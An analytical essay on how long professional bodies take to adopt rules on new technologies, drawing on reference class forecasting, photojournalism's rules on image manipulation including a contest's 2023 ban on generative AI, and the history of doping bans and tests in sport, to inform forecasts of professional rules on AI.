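# How quickly professional bodies adopt rules on new technologies: historical base rates and what they imply for AI

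## Base rates, professional bodies and the kinds of rule they make

Professional bodies are organisations that set rules of conduct for an occupation or a field. They include lawyers' associations, medical licensing boards, sports federations, groups of scholarly publishers and standards organisations. Sometimes a new technology makes their existing rules unclear or easy to evade, an event called a technology shock here. Most bodies eventually respond with new rules, months to decades later. These past delays are the natural starting point for estimating how soon professions will write rules on artificial intelligence (AI).

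The delay depends heavily on what counts as a rule. In 1928 the federation that governs athletics worldwide became the first international sports federation to ban doping. World Athletics' *A Piece of Anti-Doping History* (2006) reprints the text, which threatened athletes with suspension for knowingly using stimulants. Sport Integrity Australia's *The History of Anti-Doping* dates the first Olympic doping controls to 1968, at Grenoble and Mexico. A historian could reasonably give either year as the date sport acted against doping, depending on whether they count the ban or the controls. The two dates also involve different organisations, since the athletics federation does not run the Olympics.

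### Forecasting from similar cases

A base rate is how often, or how quickly, something has happened in a set of comparable past cases, called the reference class. Forecasters take the outside view when they start from a reference class, and the inside view when they reason from the details of the case at hand, such as its plan, people and progress so far.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, in *Beware the ‘inside view’*, recounts the episode that led to the distinction. In the 1970s he assembled a team to write a school textbook on judgment and decision making. After about a year, the members privately estimated how long they would need to submit a finished draft, and their answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert, Seymour Fox, how similar teams had fared. Fox, whose own estimate had been in line with the others', said that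 about 40 per cent of those teams had never finished and the rest had taken between seven and ten years. Kahneman's team took eight more years to finish the book.

Fox's record gives the share of teams that finished and the time they took, and a forecast needs both. A forecast of "seven to ten years" would have ignored the two-in-five chance that the book would never appear. Similarly, some professional bodies never write a rule, so an average over only those that did will make the typical wait look shorter than it is.

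Kahneman calls the accuracy of the seven-to-ten-year forecast a fluke and does not rely on it. He argues that a well-chosen reference class gives a rough idea of the right magnitude, which the forecaster then adjusts. For example, someone who knows only that a woman lives in New York would guess the average height of women there, and would guess higher on learning that her son is the starting centre of his high school basketball team. People seldom start from a reference class unprompted. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, an article on risk-taking in organisations, argues that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique and so neglect the statistics of the past.

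Planners of large construction projects have turned the outside view into a procedure called reference class forecasting. They collect comparable finished projects, work out how far those overran their budgets or schedules, and raise the new estimate accordingly. For railways, past overruns imply that planners need to add 40 per cent to the initial cost estimate for an even chance of staying within budget, and 68 per cent to cut the risk of an overrun to one in ten. Those figures come from the planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg and are cited in *Reference class forecasting*, a review by Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues of 61 articles on the method from 2001 to 2025.

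Cantarelli and colleagues judge the evidence generally positive but mixed. Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016) compared the method with two standard forecasting techniques on real project data and found that it did best for both time and cost. According to the review, this advantage held only where the past projects were similar enough to the new one. Other studies in the review found no benefit. In a Danish megaproject, cost estimates stayed as political as before, and in Icelandic road building, the existing forecasts were already good. Critics also object that a record of past projects can be used to measure known risks but not to anticipate new kinds of surprises.

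It is often hard to find enough similar cases, especially for new things. Nobody has built a fusion power plant, so one group of researchers proposed a reference class of non-fusion projects with similar novelty and complexity. Forecasting AI rules poses nearly the same problem. The record for AI itself is short, so most of the reference class has to come from other technologies.

Whether a body will adopt a rule by a given date is a yes-or-no question about an institution, so it is more like the questions in geopolitical forecasting tournaments than like estimating a railway budget. The evidence from those tournaments on the whole favours using comparison classes. Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, trained a program to detect comparison classes in forecasters' written reasons and applied it to tournaments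 sponsored by the US intelligence community. Among 485 forecasters recruited through an online labour marketplace, use of comparison classes correlated with accuracy at 0.18. In an earlier and larger tournament, with 1,948 yearly records of individual forecasters, the correlation was 0.32, the highest for any text feature they measured.

These associations are real but modest. Squaring them gives the share of the variation in accuracy associated with comparison classes, about 3 per cent in the first case and 10 per cent in the second. Longer explanations also went with better forecasts, and explanations that used comparison classes tended to be longer, but comparison classes predicted accuracy better than length did. The evidence that using comparison classes causes better forecasts is weaker. The tournament organisers randomly assigned some forecasters to training that taught comparison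 classes among other habits. The trained forecasters did better, but it is unclear how much of the gain came from that habit. Karvetski and colleagues warn that real insight into an unusual decision maker will sometimes predict better than a crude class that lumps unlike cases together.

Language models show a similar small effect. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025), telling models to start with base rates improved their Brier score by 0.016 on average. (The Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, so lower is better.) Telling them to consider several reference classes improved it by 0.009, which could easily be chance.

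These points support starting from the base rate and moving far from it only for a specific reason. The base rate is not a substitute for knowing the particular case.

### What professional bodies can do to their members

How much a professional body's rules matter depends on its power to enforce them, and that power varies a good deal.

A sports federation controls entry to competition, and an athlete who wants to compete internationally usually has no alternative to it. The 1928 athletics rule already used this power in full. It provided for suspending competitors and excluded anyone who helped them from any place where the federation's rules applied.

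Licensing regulators, such as the boards and courts that admit doctors and lawyers to practice, have the legal power to suspend or withdraw the right to work in the occupation. Their authority usually covers a single state or country, so a profession can have dozens of regulators that each decide independently.

A voluntary association has less formal power, because a member it expels can often carry on working. Its influence comes mostly from employers who write its code into contracts, courts that treat the code as evidence of good practice, and regulators that copy it. Some associations draft model rules for this purpose, but these bind nobody until a regulator adopts them.

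Publishers and journal editors have more power over a piece of work than over its author. They can reject a manuscript or retract an article, but most authors do not belong to any organization the publisher runs, and they encounter its rules as conditions of submission.

Standards organisations write technical documents and generally cannot punish anyone for ignoring them. A standard gains force when a buyer requires it in a contract, a certifier audits against it, or a legislator cites it in a statute.

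The athletics federation's congress accepted the principle of a doping ban at one meeting and, according to World Athletics, settled the wording the next day. This fits poorly with the plausible idea that bodies with the heaviest penalties move most slowly because their members have the most to lose and will contest the text.

### The ladder of rules

A lag is the time from a stated starting event to a stated kind of rule. To compare lags across professions, one has to say which kind. Five are enough for the purpose:

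1. Public statement. The body acknowledges in public that the technology raises a problem. Members have no new duties.
2. Guidance. The body advises members on how their existing duties apply. Nobody can breach the advice itself, although a disciplinary panel may well consult it when deciding whether someone breached the underlying duty.
3. Binding rule. The body adopts text whose breach can bring discipline, exclusion or rejection.
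4. Adoption by most of the field. More than half of the comparable bodies have the rule. The spread from the first adopter to the others is diffusion.
5. Enforcement. Someone detects breaches and punishes them in practice.

The kinds of rule are numbered roughly from least to most demanding, but bodies do not always adopt them in that order. A body can go straight to a ban without first issuing guidance. Sport had a binding anti-doping rule in 1928 and Olympic testing in 1968, but its organisations still had differing rules at the end of the century. The Olympic movement and public authorities created the World Anti-Doping Agency in 1999 to harmonise them, according to *Brief History of Anti-Doping*. Some parts of sport therefore enforced rules decades before sport had a common one.

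Lawyers and policy analysts often use a simpler division between hard law and soft law. Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021) defines hard law as laws and regulations, and soft law as measures, such as guidelines, codes of conduct and private standards, that are not directly legally enforceable but can still create substantive obligations. The division is useful for legislators but poorly suited to measuring how fast professions act, because it puts a sports federation's doping ban, which can end a career, in the same category as non-binding advice. The step from guidance to binding rule is usually the one that matters to the people subject to the rules, and the ladder shows it.

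Separating guidance from binding rules also helps forecasters avoid a mistake. A committee can often publish guidance on its own authority, whereas a binding rule tends to need drafting, consultation and a vote. A forecaster who compares past binding rules with present guidance will conclude that professions have sped up, even if they haven't.

### The pacing problem

Much of the writing on technology and rules assumes that the rules come too late. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, states the usual form of this assumption, known as the pacing problem, in ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018): "the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation". The fullest early statement of the problem is a book edited by Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011), *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies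 and Legal-Ethical Oversight*. Andrew Askland's introduction argues that regulators draft rules to fit a technology at one moment, and when the technology changes, the new version falls outside the wording. His example is privacy rules for information technology. In the foreword, Peter French predicts that if society lets the lag increase, it will grow exponentially until law and ethics become irrelevant.

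How far technology outpaces policy is disputed. *Does technology really outpace policy, and does it matter* (Aspray and Doty, 2023) sets out twelve arguments for the claim, drawn mainly from weaknesses of American policy making, and seven criticisms of it. In its weakest form the claim is nearly trivial, since few bodies write rules for technologies that their members have not begun to use. The American Academy of Actuaries' *The Pacing Problem Unplugged* treats some delay as normal and reserves the term "pacing problem" for a lag that is "inordinate and unreasonable". That definition is sensible, but applying it requires base rates that show how long an ordinary lag is.

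Faster rulemaking may not be better. *Tech policy is only frustrating 90% of the time*, from the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, argues that policy does not have to move as fast as technology because it is concerned with technology's effects. This argument is stronger for professions than for governments. A lawyer's duty to keep a client's secrets covers chatbots as well as filing cabinets, so a profession with no rule that mentions AI may still have rules that govern its use. Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, uses finance theory to argue that delay can itself be valuable, since a government that changes its rules for every innovation risks getting them wrong.

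Most of this literature is about legislatures and government agencies. Professional bodies might be quicker because they are smaller, know their field better and can often amend their own codes, but they also depend on volunteers and on the consent of the people they regulate, which might slow them down. This section treats the pacing problem as a claim to test. The claim holds for professional bodies to the extent that binding rules and enforcement arrive years after members take up a technology, and harm or confusion builds up in the meantime. It fails where bodies act within months or where existing rules work without amendment.

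How quickly professional bodies adopt rules on AI matters to people making decisions now. A hospital or law firm buying an AI system wants to know whether a regulator will restrict its use before the purchase has paid for itself. Practitioners want to know when a choice currently left to their judgement could become a disciplinary offence. Governments have to decide whether to legislate or leave the matter to the professions, and that decision depends heavily on whether the professions are likely to take two years or twenty.

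## Measuring the delay: altered news photographs

A report of a lag has to specify the starting event, the professional body, and the kind of rule that counts as adoption. The claim "Photojournalism took nine years to ban digital manipulation" leaves all three vague. If the body still has no such rule when observation ends, the case is censored, meaning we know only that the lag is longer than the time observed.

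The ladder of rules supplies the stopping events. Five starting events are in common use:

- Invention: someone shows that the thing can be done.
- Commercial product: a firm sells it to practitioners or their employers.
- Mass use: a large share of practitioners use it in ordinary work.
- First scandal: a particular use draws public complaint.
- First formal proposal: someone puts a written rule to the profession for adoption.

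These events can be decades apart. News photography is a good test because most of them can be dated there, and because it shows why counting from invention is misleading. Bersak (2006), in *Ethics in Photojournalism*, dates the first permanent photograph to 1826 and the first photographs in The New York Times to 1896. People have altered photographs for nearly as long as they have made them, by pasting politicians' heads onto other bodies and removing rivals who had fallen from favour. Counting from 1826 would give a delay of more than 160 years before the first rule on digital alteration, but for most of that time computers could not yet alter photographs.

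### The pyramids cover

In the early 1980s magazines and newspapers began buying digital imaging machines, most often from Scitex. *Photographs that lie* (Lasica, 1989) put the price at $300,000 to $2 million each. Publishers bought them mainly to save money, since staff could lay out pictures and send them by satellite to distant printing plants without a darkroom. The machines also let staff alter a picture invisibly.

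National Geographic's February 1982 cover showed a camel train in front of the pyramids at Giza. Gordon Gahan had taken a horizontal photograph, and the magazine's staff moved the pyramids closer together to fit the vertical cover. According to the Hoax Museum's *The Case of the Moving Pyramids*, perhaps nobody would have noticed if Gahan had not complained. Goldberg (2016) recalls "a deserved firestorm" in *How We Spot Altered Pictures*, the magazine's own account.

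Fred Ritchin, a photography teacher and critic, remembers something different. He wrote about the cover in The New York Times Magazine and expected photojournalists to demand a labelling system. Estes (2019), in *Reframe*, reports that he received three letters, including one from a literary agent offering representation and another from four men who had cancelled their subscriptions to National Geographic. Both recollections date from more than thirty years after the event, and they are compatible if readers were angry and the profession was not. In that case, the "first scandal" is a problematic start date for measuring the delay, because the outrage that matters for a professional rule is among the people who would have to write it, and in 1982 there seems to have been little.

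Individual publications acted sooner than the profession. By 1989 an associate art director at National Geographic had told Lasica that the magazine would never again use the Scitex to move a wonder of the world in a photograph. The Asbury Park Press, a New Jersey newspaper, banned electronic tampering with news photographs after one of its editors removed a man from the middle of a picture and filled the gap with a copied piece of wall. Lasica noted that most newspapers already forbade retouching news photographs, but it was unclear whether editors would count changes made on the new machines as retouching. The Orange County Register had turned the sky a smog-free blue in every outdoor photograph it ran of the 1984 Olympics.

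### The photographers' association writes a rule

Adobe released the first version of Photoshop in February 1990. That year the Associated Press switched to digital processing of its pictures, and its executive photo editor issued an internal policy on them. The core of the policy, as reprinted in Nieman Reports, is that the agency "does not alter photographs". The chair of the ethics committee of the National Press Photographers Association (NPPA), the main American body for news photographers, later dated photography's move from film to digital to 1990 in News Photographer's *So Long, John* (2014).

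The National Press Photographers Association approved a statement of principle on digital manipulation in November 1990, revised it in July 1991 and wrote it into its bylaws in June 1995, according to iMediaEthics' *NPPA has specific ethics code for digital photography*. Poynter (2002), the website of a journalism school, dates the statement to 1991, probably because it counts from the revision. The eight-month difference matters little if the delay is measured from National Geographic's altered pyramid photograph of 1982, but it nearly doubles the delay measured from Photoshop's release, from nine months to seventeen.

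RTDNA's *Guidelines for Digital Manipulation* reproduces the 1990 statement, in which the association reaffirms accuracy as the benchmark of the profession and applies the existing guidelines for fair reporting to electronic changes. The association also declares that altering the editorial content of a photograph "in any degree" breaches its ethical standards. The statement applies an old duty to a new tool, as guidance does, but its language of breach belongs to a binding rule. It was probably guidance, and the 1995 bylaw was probably the binding rule. Members agree to abide by the association's code of ethics when they apply to join, according to Haynes Boone's *nppa adds anti harassment standard*. Classing the 1990 statement as binding would shorten the lag by four years and seven months.

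Punishment came from employers. The Los Angeles Times fired Brian Walski in 2003 over an altered picture from Iraq. Allan Detrich, a staff photographer at the Toledo Blade in Ohio, lost his job in 2007 after submitting nearly 80 doctored images in 14 weeks. The Blade credited Donald Winslow, who reported on the case for the association's website, with first alerting the paper, but the association's bylaws gave it no power to keep Detrich from working.

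The photographers' body responded to Photoshop within a year, but the Society for News Design, whose members lay out pages in the same newsrooms, took sixteen. Its members had been making images in Photoshop throughout the 1990s, but it did not assemble a group to write a code of ethics until June 2005. The group had a draft by the following February. Van Wagener (2006) asked Kenny Irby, who helped to write the draft and had advised on the photographers' code, what had prompted the new code. Irby could name no single cause and said that members had long debated the need. One likely reason for the difference is that photographers already sold their work as evidence, while designers, according to Van Wagener, only gradually came to see themselves as journalists.

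### The icon that did not catch on

Another proposal came from New York University, where a programme appointed a committee in the autumn of 1991 to draft standards for labelling photographs. *Standards for Photography's Cutting Edge* (Boyle, 1992) lists its five members: Ritchin, picture editors from The New York Times and Newsweek, a photographer from the Magnum agency, and the head of the American Society of Magazine Photographers. They proposed the voluntary labels "retouched" for cosmetic changes, "composite" for pictures with objects added or removed, and "photo-reportage" for unaltered news pictures.

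About 90 photographers, editors and media executives discussed the scheme at a conference in June 1992. Most agreed that the industry needed labels, especially for pictures with added or removed objects, but they disagreed about the definitions and whether every picture should carry a label. Michael Morse of the NPPA supported labelling but doubted that readers would ever learn so many categories.

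In May 1994 the committee proposed something simpler, an icon to tell readers whether a picture was lens-based or computer-generated. The icon was a small square enclosing a circle, with or without a slash. According to Estes, the magazine photographers' society and Airone, an Italian magazine, adopted it, and the press discussed it widely. In Ritchin's words, though, it "never really caught on in a big way".

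The icon failed as a common symbol, which would have been useful to readers only if the whole industry had adopted it at about the same time. The idea itself was neither eccentric nor unworkable. Its sponsors held senior posts at leading publications, and by 1992 Norway's press council already required a logo marking altered photographs as a *montasje*. Part of the idea survived, since many newsroom codes now direct editors to caption an altered picture as a "photo-illustration".

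Histories tend to overlook failures like this one. *The Integrity of the Image* (Campbell 2014), a study of photographic standards discussed below, mentions the icon only in a footnote. A researcher who starts with the rules now in force and traces each one back to its origin will find the NPPA statement and miss the icon. The record will then show one successful proposal that went from statement to bylaws in under five years. A researcher who starts with the proposals will also find the icon, which had still not spread twenty-five years later. Two cases are far too few to estimate a rate, but the same selection bias affects any pooled record assembled from surviving rules.

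### World Press Photo and the problem of checking

The World Press Photo foundation runs an annual contest for professional news and documentary photographers. Its first entry rule on manipulation came into force in 2009, according to its *Why manipulation matters*. The rule barred changes to the content of an image and allowed only retouching that met "currently accepted standards in the industry". The jury had the final say and could ask for the original file. The first punishment came within about a year, when the contest disqualified Stepan Rudik in 2010 for removing a detail from a photograph.

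Routine checking took longer. From 2014 the contest required original camera files for every entry still in contention late in the judging, and an independent expert compared them with the submitted versions. That year's jury disqualified a number of entries, some because heavy toning had obscured details. On the ladder, the contest had a binding rule and one visible punishment by 2010, but it had no working means of detection until five years after the rule.

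Another gap in the 2009 rule was that it bound entrants to the industry's accepted standards, which nobody had researched. In June 2014, World Press Photo commissioned David Campbell to find out what they were. Campbell approached 95 people in 19 countries, including directors of photography, senior photo editors, agency staff and forensics experts, and 45 of them, from 15 countries, took part. The study also compared written codes.

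Campbell found a "de facto global consensus". Every respondent regarded adding or removing content as unacceptable in news and documentary pictures. Every respondent also accepted minor adjustments to tone, colour and cropping, but none could say where the limit was. Formal codes were less common than unwritten convention, even in North America and Europe, and the respondents supplied only two written policies from outside North America.

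The agreement is striking, but the sample is limited. Campbell chose the countries that had sent the most entrants to the 2014 contest and looked for respondents at well-regarded organisations. More than half of those approached did not take part, and an editor with lax standards had little reason to talk to a researcher working for the best-known contest in the field. The study is good evidence that leading newsrooms shared a norm in 2014 and weaker evidence about everyone else.

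Whether photojournalism reached the fourth rung of the ladder, adoption by most of the field, depends on what counts as adoption. If written rules are required, it probably had not reached that rung by 2014, almost 25 years after the NPPA statement. If a shared norm is enough, it may have done so before the statement, since Lasica found that most newspapers banned retouching in the 1980s. A long delay before a written rule therefore does not necessarily mean that practitioners were unconstrained in the meantime.

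Campbell thought the norm's wording was outdated. Editors justified minor changes by comparing them with darkroom techniques, but skilled printers could fake almost anything in a darkroom. Digital cameras also produce no untouched original to compare with, because software computes two-thirds of the colour samples in every picture. World Press Photo consulted internationally in 2015 and revised its rules for the 2016 contest. The new rules bar entrants from adding, rearranging, reversing, distorting or removing people or objects in the frame. They still govern the contest.

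### The contest's rules on AI

Image generators reached the public in 2022, and that August Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, which anyone could download. World Press Photo published its first rules on them in November 2023. It barred generated images and generative fill, a tool that paints new content into a picture, from its three main categories, and described this as a clarification rather than a real change. It allowed generative AI in a fourth category, Open Format, as long as lens-based photographs remained central to the work. Open Format winners had often laid graphics and text over their pictures, and the organisers thought it made no sense to limit the tools used for those parts.

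Photographers objected loudly, and the organisers gave way within days. World Press Photo's *Rules change prohibits generative AI images in all categories* (2023), dated 20 November, extended the ban to the Open Format category. PetaPixel's *World Press Photo Contest Backtracks on AI After Photographer Backlash* (2023) attributes the reversal to the outrage. The ban remains in World Press Photo's *Frequently asked questions* for the 2027 contest, which is scheduled to accept entries from 1 December 2026 to 13 January 2027.

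The line between acceptable editing and manipulation is still unclear where Campbell found it unclear. World Press Photo's *What counts as manipulation* permits AI tools for reducing noise or selecting objects, but only up to a point that the organisers and the jury decide. It rules out AI enlargers such as Topaz Photo AI entirely, because they add detail that was not in the original photograph.

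The ban came fifteen months after Stable Diffusion, while the contest's first manipulation rule came about nineteen years after Photoshop. These delays are not directly comparable, because in 2009 the organisers had to write a new rule, whereas in 2023 they extended one that already excluded added content and was backed by forensic checks. They also issue entry rules for every contest, so they could amend them regularly without a vote of members. A forecaster considering how quickly a profession will adopt rules on AI should first find out whether it already has a rule that could be extended to cover AI.

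### Choosing the clock

The table gives the lag to four rules under five starting events. The two contest dates are known only to the year.

| Clock starts at | NPPA statement, Nov 1990 | NPPA bylaws, June 1995 | Contest rule, 2009 | Contest file checks, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First permanent photograph, 1826 | 164 years | 169 years | 183 years | 188 years |
| Pyramids cover, Feb 1982 | 8 years 9 months | 13 years 4 months | about 27 years | about 32 years |
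| Desktop photo-editing software on sale, by June 1989 | at least 1 year 5 months | at least 6 years | about 20 years | about 25 years |
| First release of Photoshop, Feb 1990 | 9 months | 5 years 4 months | about 19 years | about 24 years |
| NPPA statement, Nov 1990 | none | 4 years 7 months | about 18 years | about 23 years |

The association's statement came nearly nine years after the pyramid scandal but within nine months of Photoshop's release. Neither figure is a fair measure of how fast the association reacts. Counting from the scandal makes it look too slow, because in 1982 a machine that could move a pyramid cost at least as much as a house, and few members could have misused one. Photoshop seems the natural starting point only because it later dominated the market, and counting from its release makes the association look too quick. Half a dozen desktop programs were already on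 sale by 1989, and Morse warned in print that year that readers had no idea how much alteration was going on.

Hindsight can also make a scandal look like the cause of a rule. In June 1994 Time darkened the police photograph of O.J. Simpson on its cover and drew accusations of racism. The NPPA added its statement to the bylaws a year later. Someone who wanted to show that scandals produce binding rules within twelve months could measure the delay from the cover, without any evidence that it influenced the vote.

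The remedy is to choose a starting date that suits the forecasting question, before looking at the lags. The most common question is whether a body whose members already use a technology will have a binding rule by some date. For that question, the best starting date is when use became widespread, though this is also the hardest to pin down. World Press Photo says only that digital tools became commonly available in the 1990s, so by that measure the NPPA may have had its statement before most of its members had the software. A forecaster has to fix a threshold in advance, such as half of members using the tool at work, and accept some error in the date they crossed it.

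A buyer who wants to know how long a new system will stay unrestricted should count from its commercial release, because that is when the buyer pays for it. Counting from a scandal suits a question asked just after one, provided that the reference class includes scandals that led to no rules. Counting from a proposal suits a draft already under consideration, provided that the reference class includes the icons as well as the bylaws. Counting from invention is useful only for technologies not yet on sale, and then only as a very loose upper limit.

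A forecaster has to use the same kind of starting point for AI as for past technologies. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, was a cheap product that spread widely, so the comparable date in photography is 1990. Comparing a delay measured from ChatGPT's release with the nine years that followed the pyramids cover would make almost any profession look prompt.

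## From a ban to an enforced ban: doping in sport

World Press Photo banned manipulation five years before it routinely checked for it. In sport, the gap between a ban and a working check was four decades in one case and zero in others. A doping rule therefore needs two dates, one for when a body adopts the ban and one for when officials can detect and punish breaches.

### Forty years without a test

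On 7 August 1928, while its delegates were in Amsterdam for the Olympics, the athletics federation voted to ban stimulants. Vettenniemi (2010), in *Miksi doping kiellettiin 1928?*, a Finnish study of why the federation acted, finds that nobody could check what an athlete had taken. The rule covered stimulants "not normally employed", and Lauri Pihkala, one of the Finnish delegates, complained in print that year that this was an elastic notion. Vettenniemi concludes that the ban was symbolic for decades. Testing was already a familiar idea, since racing officials had begun checking horses' saliva for drugs in the 1910s.

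The International Olympic Committee (IOC) copied the athletics rule almost word for word in 1938. Wassong (2026), in *Institutionelle Entwicklungslinien der Anti-Doping-Politik des Internationalen Olympischen Komitees*, notes that the text went into the minutes of a meeting, not the Olympic Charter. It entered the Charter in 1946, among the resolutions on amateur status, according to Ritchie in *Cops and Robbers?*. The IOC then did very little for more than a decade. Wassong blames the war only in part. Olympic officials also thought of doping as a vice of professionals and believed their own athletes were amateurs.

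In 1960 the Danish cyclist Knud Enemark Jensen collapsed during a race at the Rome Games and died. Officials blamed amphetamines, which an autopsy had reportedly found. Dimeo, Hunt and Bowers note in *Saint or Sinner?*, a study based on the IOC's archives, that later research has challenged this account. The death still put doping on the IOC's agenda. The executive board met fifteen days afterwards but did not set up a sub-committee on doping until 1962, and the sub-committee took five years to report. The IOC also declined to take part in the first international conference on doping, which the Council of Europe held in 1963.

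In 1967 the IOC replaced the sub-committee with a Medical Commission under the Belgian prince Alexandre de Merode and wrote a doping ban into its rules. The British cyclist Tom Simpson, who had taken amphetamines, died in the Tour de France the same year. Some histories, including *Brief History of Anti-Doping*, date the commission to 1961, probably because of the sub-committee's earlier work.

The Olympic movement took seven years after Jensen's death to adopt a clear rule and eight to run its first official tests. The commission settled its list of banned drugs in time for the Winter Games at Grenoble in February 1968. The list, as reprinted in the IOC Medical Commission's *1968 List of Prohibited Classes of Substances and Prohibited Methods* (1968), had five classes: amphetamine-like drugs, other stimulants such as strychnine, narcotics, antidepressants and major tranquillisers. Laboratories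 could detect far fewer drugs than the list banned. At Grenoble they tested for alcohol, amphetamines, ephedrine and cannabis, and Wassong describes the controls as badly coordinated. In Mexico City that October, a Swedish pentathlete tested positive for alcohol and his team lost its bronze medal.

The IOC's president, Avery Brundage, did not want the IOC to run the tests. He told de Merode in August 1968 that the IOC's responsibility was to have sensible regulations, adequate facilities and correct methods, "and that is all!" Several federations objected to testing altogether, though football and cycling had begun it in 1966, according to EBSCO's *Athlete drug testing*. The first large programme came at Munich in 1972, with more than 2,000 tests and seven positive results. Enforcement therefore began 38 to 44 years after the 1928 vote, depending on which of these events counts as enforcement.

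### When sport banned steroids

Anabolic steroids, which are testosterone and its synthetic relatives, help athletes build muscle and recover from training. An American team doctor, John Ziegler, gave testosterone to weightlifters in Pennsylvania after hearing at the 1954 world championships that Soviet lifters used it. In 1958 he switched to a new drug, Dianabol. Athletes were taking steroids at the Olympics by the 1960s. Of the track and field athletes surveyed anonymously at the 1972 Games, 68 per cent said they had taken steroids beforehand.

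Histories date the steroid ban to 1974, 1975 or 1976, and each year marks a real event. According to *Medicine and science in the fight against doping in sport* (Catlin, Fitch and Ljungqvist, 2008), in 1974 the athletics federation became the first sports body to ban steroids. It tested for them at that year's European championships in Rome and found no positives.

The date of the IOC's own decision to ban steroids is less certain. Fitch (2008), in *Androgenic-anabolic steroids and the Olympic Games*, puts it in 1974, after Raymond Brooks and colleagues in London had developed a test that used antibodies to detect some steroids in urine. Fitch joined the Medical Commission only in 1985, so his account is not first-hand. Dimeo and colleagues write that Brooks presented the test in 1975 and that the formal rule followed. De Merode later recalled that the commission publicised the prohibition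 between 1974 and 1976.

The published text is firmer evidence. The IOC Medical Commission's *1976 List of Prohibited Classes of Substances and Prohibited Methods* (1975), which the organisers of both 1976 Games issued in 1975, includes anabolic steroids as a class and gives five examples. Manfred Donike, a West German chemist on the commission, dates the ban to 1976 in *Medizinische Ordnung des IOC* (1979) because it first applied at that year's Games. The best reading is that athletics banned steroids in 1974 and that the IOC probably decided to do so the same year, published its rule in 1975 and first applied it in 1976.

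Even in 1976, the steroid ban applied to the Olympics before steroid testing did. The new list of banned drugs covered the Winter Games at Innsbruck in February, but none of the 390 tests there were for steroids. At Montreal that summer, 268 of the 2,001 tests were, and the IOC disqualified eight athletes, three of them medallists.

The lack of a test had evidently held the IOC back. According to Catlin and colleagues, the commission's original policy was to list only drugs that laboratories could detect. *Geneticizing Ethnicity and Diet* recounts that Brundage asked the commission in 1971 for a way to detect steroids. Technology was not the only obstacle, though. Donike recalled strong reservations and long discussions before the commission agreed to the ban. When the 1970 Commonwealth Games in Edinburgh tried out steroid testing, the organisers said in advance that they would neither punish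 nor name anyone.

### Blood, growth hormone and EPO

Several American cyclists had blood transfusions shortly before the 1984 Los Angeles Games to increase the number of red cells carrying oxygen to their muscles, a practice called blood doping. Olympic doctors considered it unethical, but the cyclists had broken no rule, because the IOC did not ban what it could not detect. After the transfusions became a public scandal, the IOC began to ban drugs and methods whether or not a test existed.

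The IOC banned blood doping in 1985, growth hormone in 1989 and erythropoietin (EPO) in 1990, according to Fitch, though Sport Integrity Australia gives 1986 for blood doping. EPO is a hormone that makes the body produce more red blood cells. A synthetic version went on sale as a medicine in the late 1980s, and it gave endurance athletes much of the benefit of a blood transfusion without the need for one. EPO had become the most important drug in doping by the time the IOC first tested for it, at the Sydney Games in 2000. Wassong dates a valid test to 2001.

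The table lists the dates for the main substances. A "working test" is one that officials could use on athletes' samples, even if it caught few athletes.

| Substance or method | First known use in sport | Ban | Working test | From ban to test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulants, in athletics | 19th century | 1928 | by 1968 | up to 40 years |
| Stimulants, at the Olympics | by 1904 | 1946 resolution, 1967 rule | 1968 | 22 years or 1 year |
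| Anabolic steroids | 1950s | 1974 in athletics, 1975 on the Olympic list | 1974 | none |
| Testosterone, by name | reportedly 1954 | about 1982 | 1982 | none |
| Blood transfusion | by 1984 | 1985 | 2004, for another person's blood | 19 years |
| Growth hormone | by 1984 | 1989 | 2004 | 15 years |
| EPO | late 1980s, suspected | 1990 | 2000 | 10 years |
| THG, a designer steroid | by 2003 | already covered as a steroid | 2003 | test came later than ban |
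| Meldonium, a heart drug | by 2015 | 2016 | by 2015 | test came first |

Some of these dates make enforcement look earlier than it was. Nobody tested positive for growth hormone until 2010. There is still no direct test for athletes who store their own blood and put it back before a race. Since 2008 cycling has used a biological passport, which tracks a rider's blood values over time and flags unnatural changes.

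### Do sports bodies ban only what they can detect?

The steroid case suggests that sports bodies wait for a test before they ban a drug, but most of the older cases in the table do not fit this pattern. Athletics banned stimulants about four decades before it could test for them, and the IOC banned transfusions, growth hormone and EPO ten to nineteen years before it could test for them. By 2008 the banned list also included gene doping, the use of gene therapy to improve performance, although Catlin and colleagues knew of no evidence that anyone had done it.

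The purpose of the rules explains the pattern better than the limits of laboratory testing do. Wassong quotes the sociologist Marcel Reinold, who argues that doping definitions before the 1960s were meant to condemn the practice and educate athletes. Vague definitions were good enough for that. Once officials began to punish people on the basis of urine samples, they needed a list of substances and test results that would survive a legal challenge. De Merode was preoccupied with that problem from the start, and it gave his commission a reason to leave drugs off the list if it could not prove their use. The commission changed course in the mid-1980s because leaving them out had become embarrassing.

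Banning a substance before a test exists puts honest athletes at a disadvantage against those who cheat undetected. But leaving it off the list until there is a test makes its use legitimate in the meantime, and Fitch regards the delay over steroids as an error in hindsight. A forecaster can expect a body to ban early if it mainly wants to declare a standard, and later if it expects to defend every penalty before a tribunal.

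### The effect of a standing list

Once a body has a list and a committee to maintain it, adding an item should be quicker than writing the first rule, and the lags to a ban do get shorter. Athletics banned steroids sixteen years after Dianabol arrived, while the ban on blood doping came within about a year of the Los Angeles Games. In the early 1980s the IOC learned that competitors in precision sports such as shooting were taking beta-blockers, heart drugs that steady the hands. In 1984 it required users to provide medical certificates, and the 18 shooters and pentathletes who did so won nine medals, according to The Conversation. Beta-blockers went on the list in 1985, for certain sports only.

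The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), which took over the list of banned drugs in 2004, now updates it each October, and the changes take effect on 1 January. It also monitors some drugs before deciding whether to ban them. In 2015 it monitored meldonium, a heart medicine, which laboratories found in 182 of 8,320 samples, more than twice the rate for any other drug. WADA banned meldonium from the start of 2016, and 172 athletes had tested positive by April.

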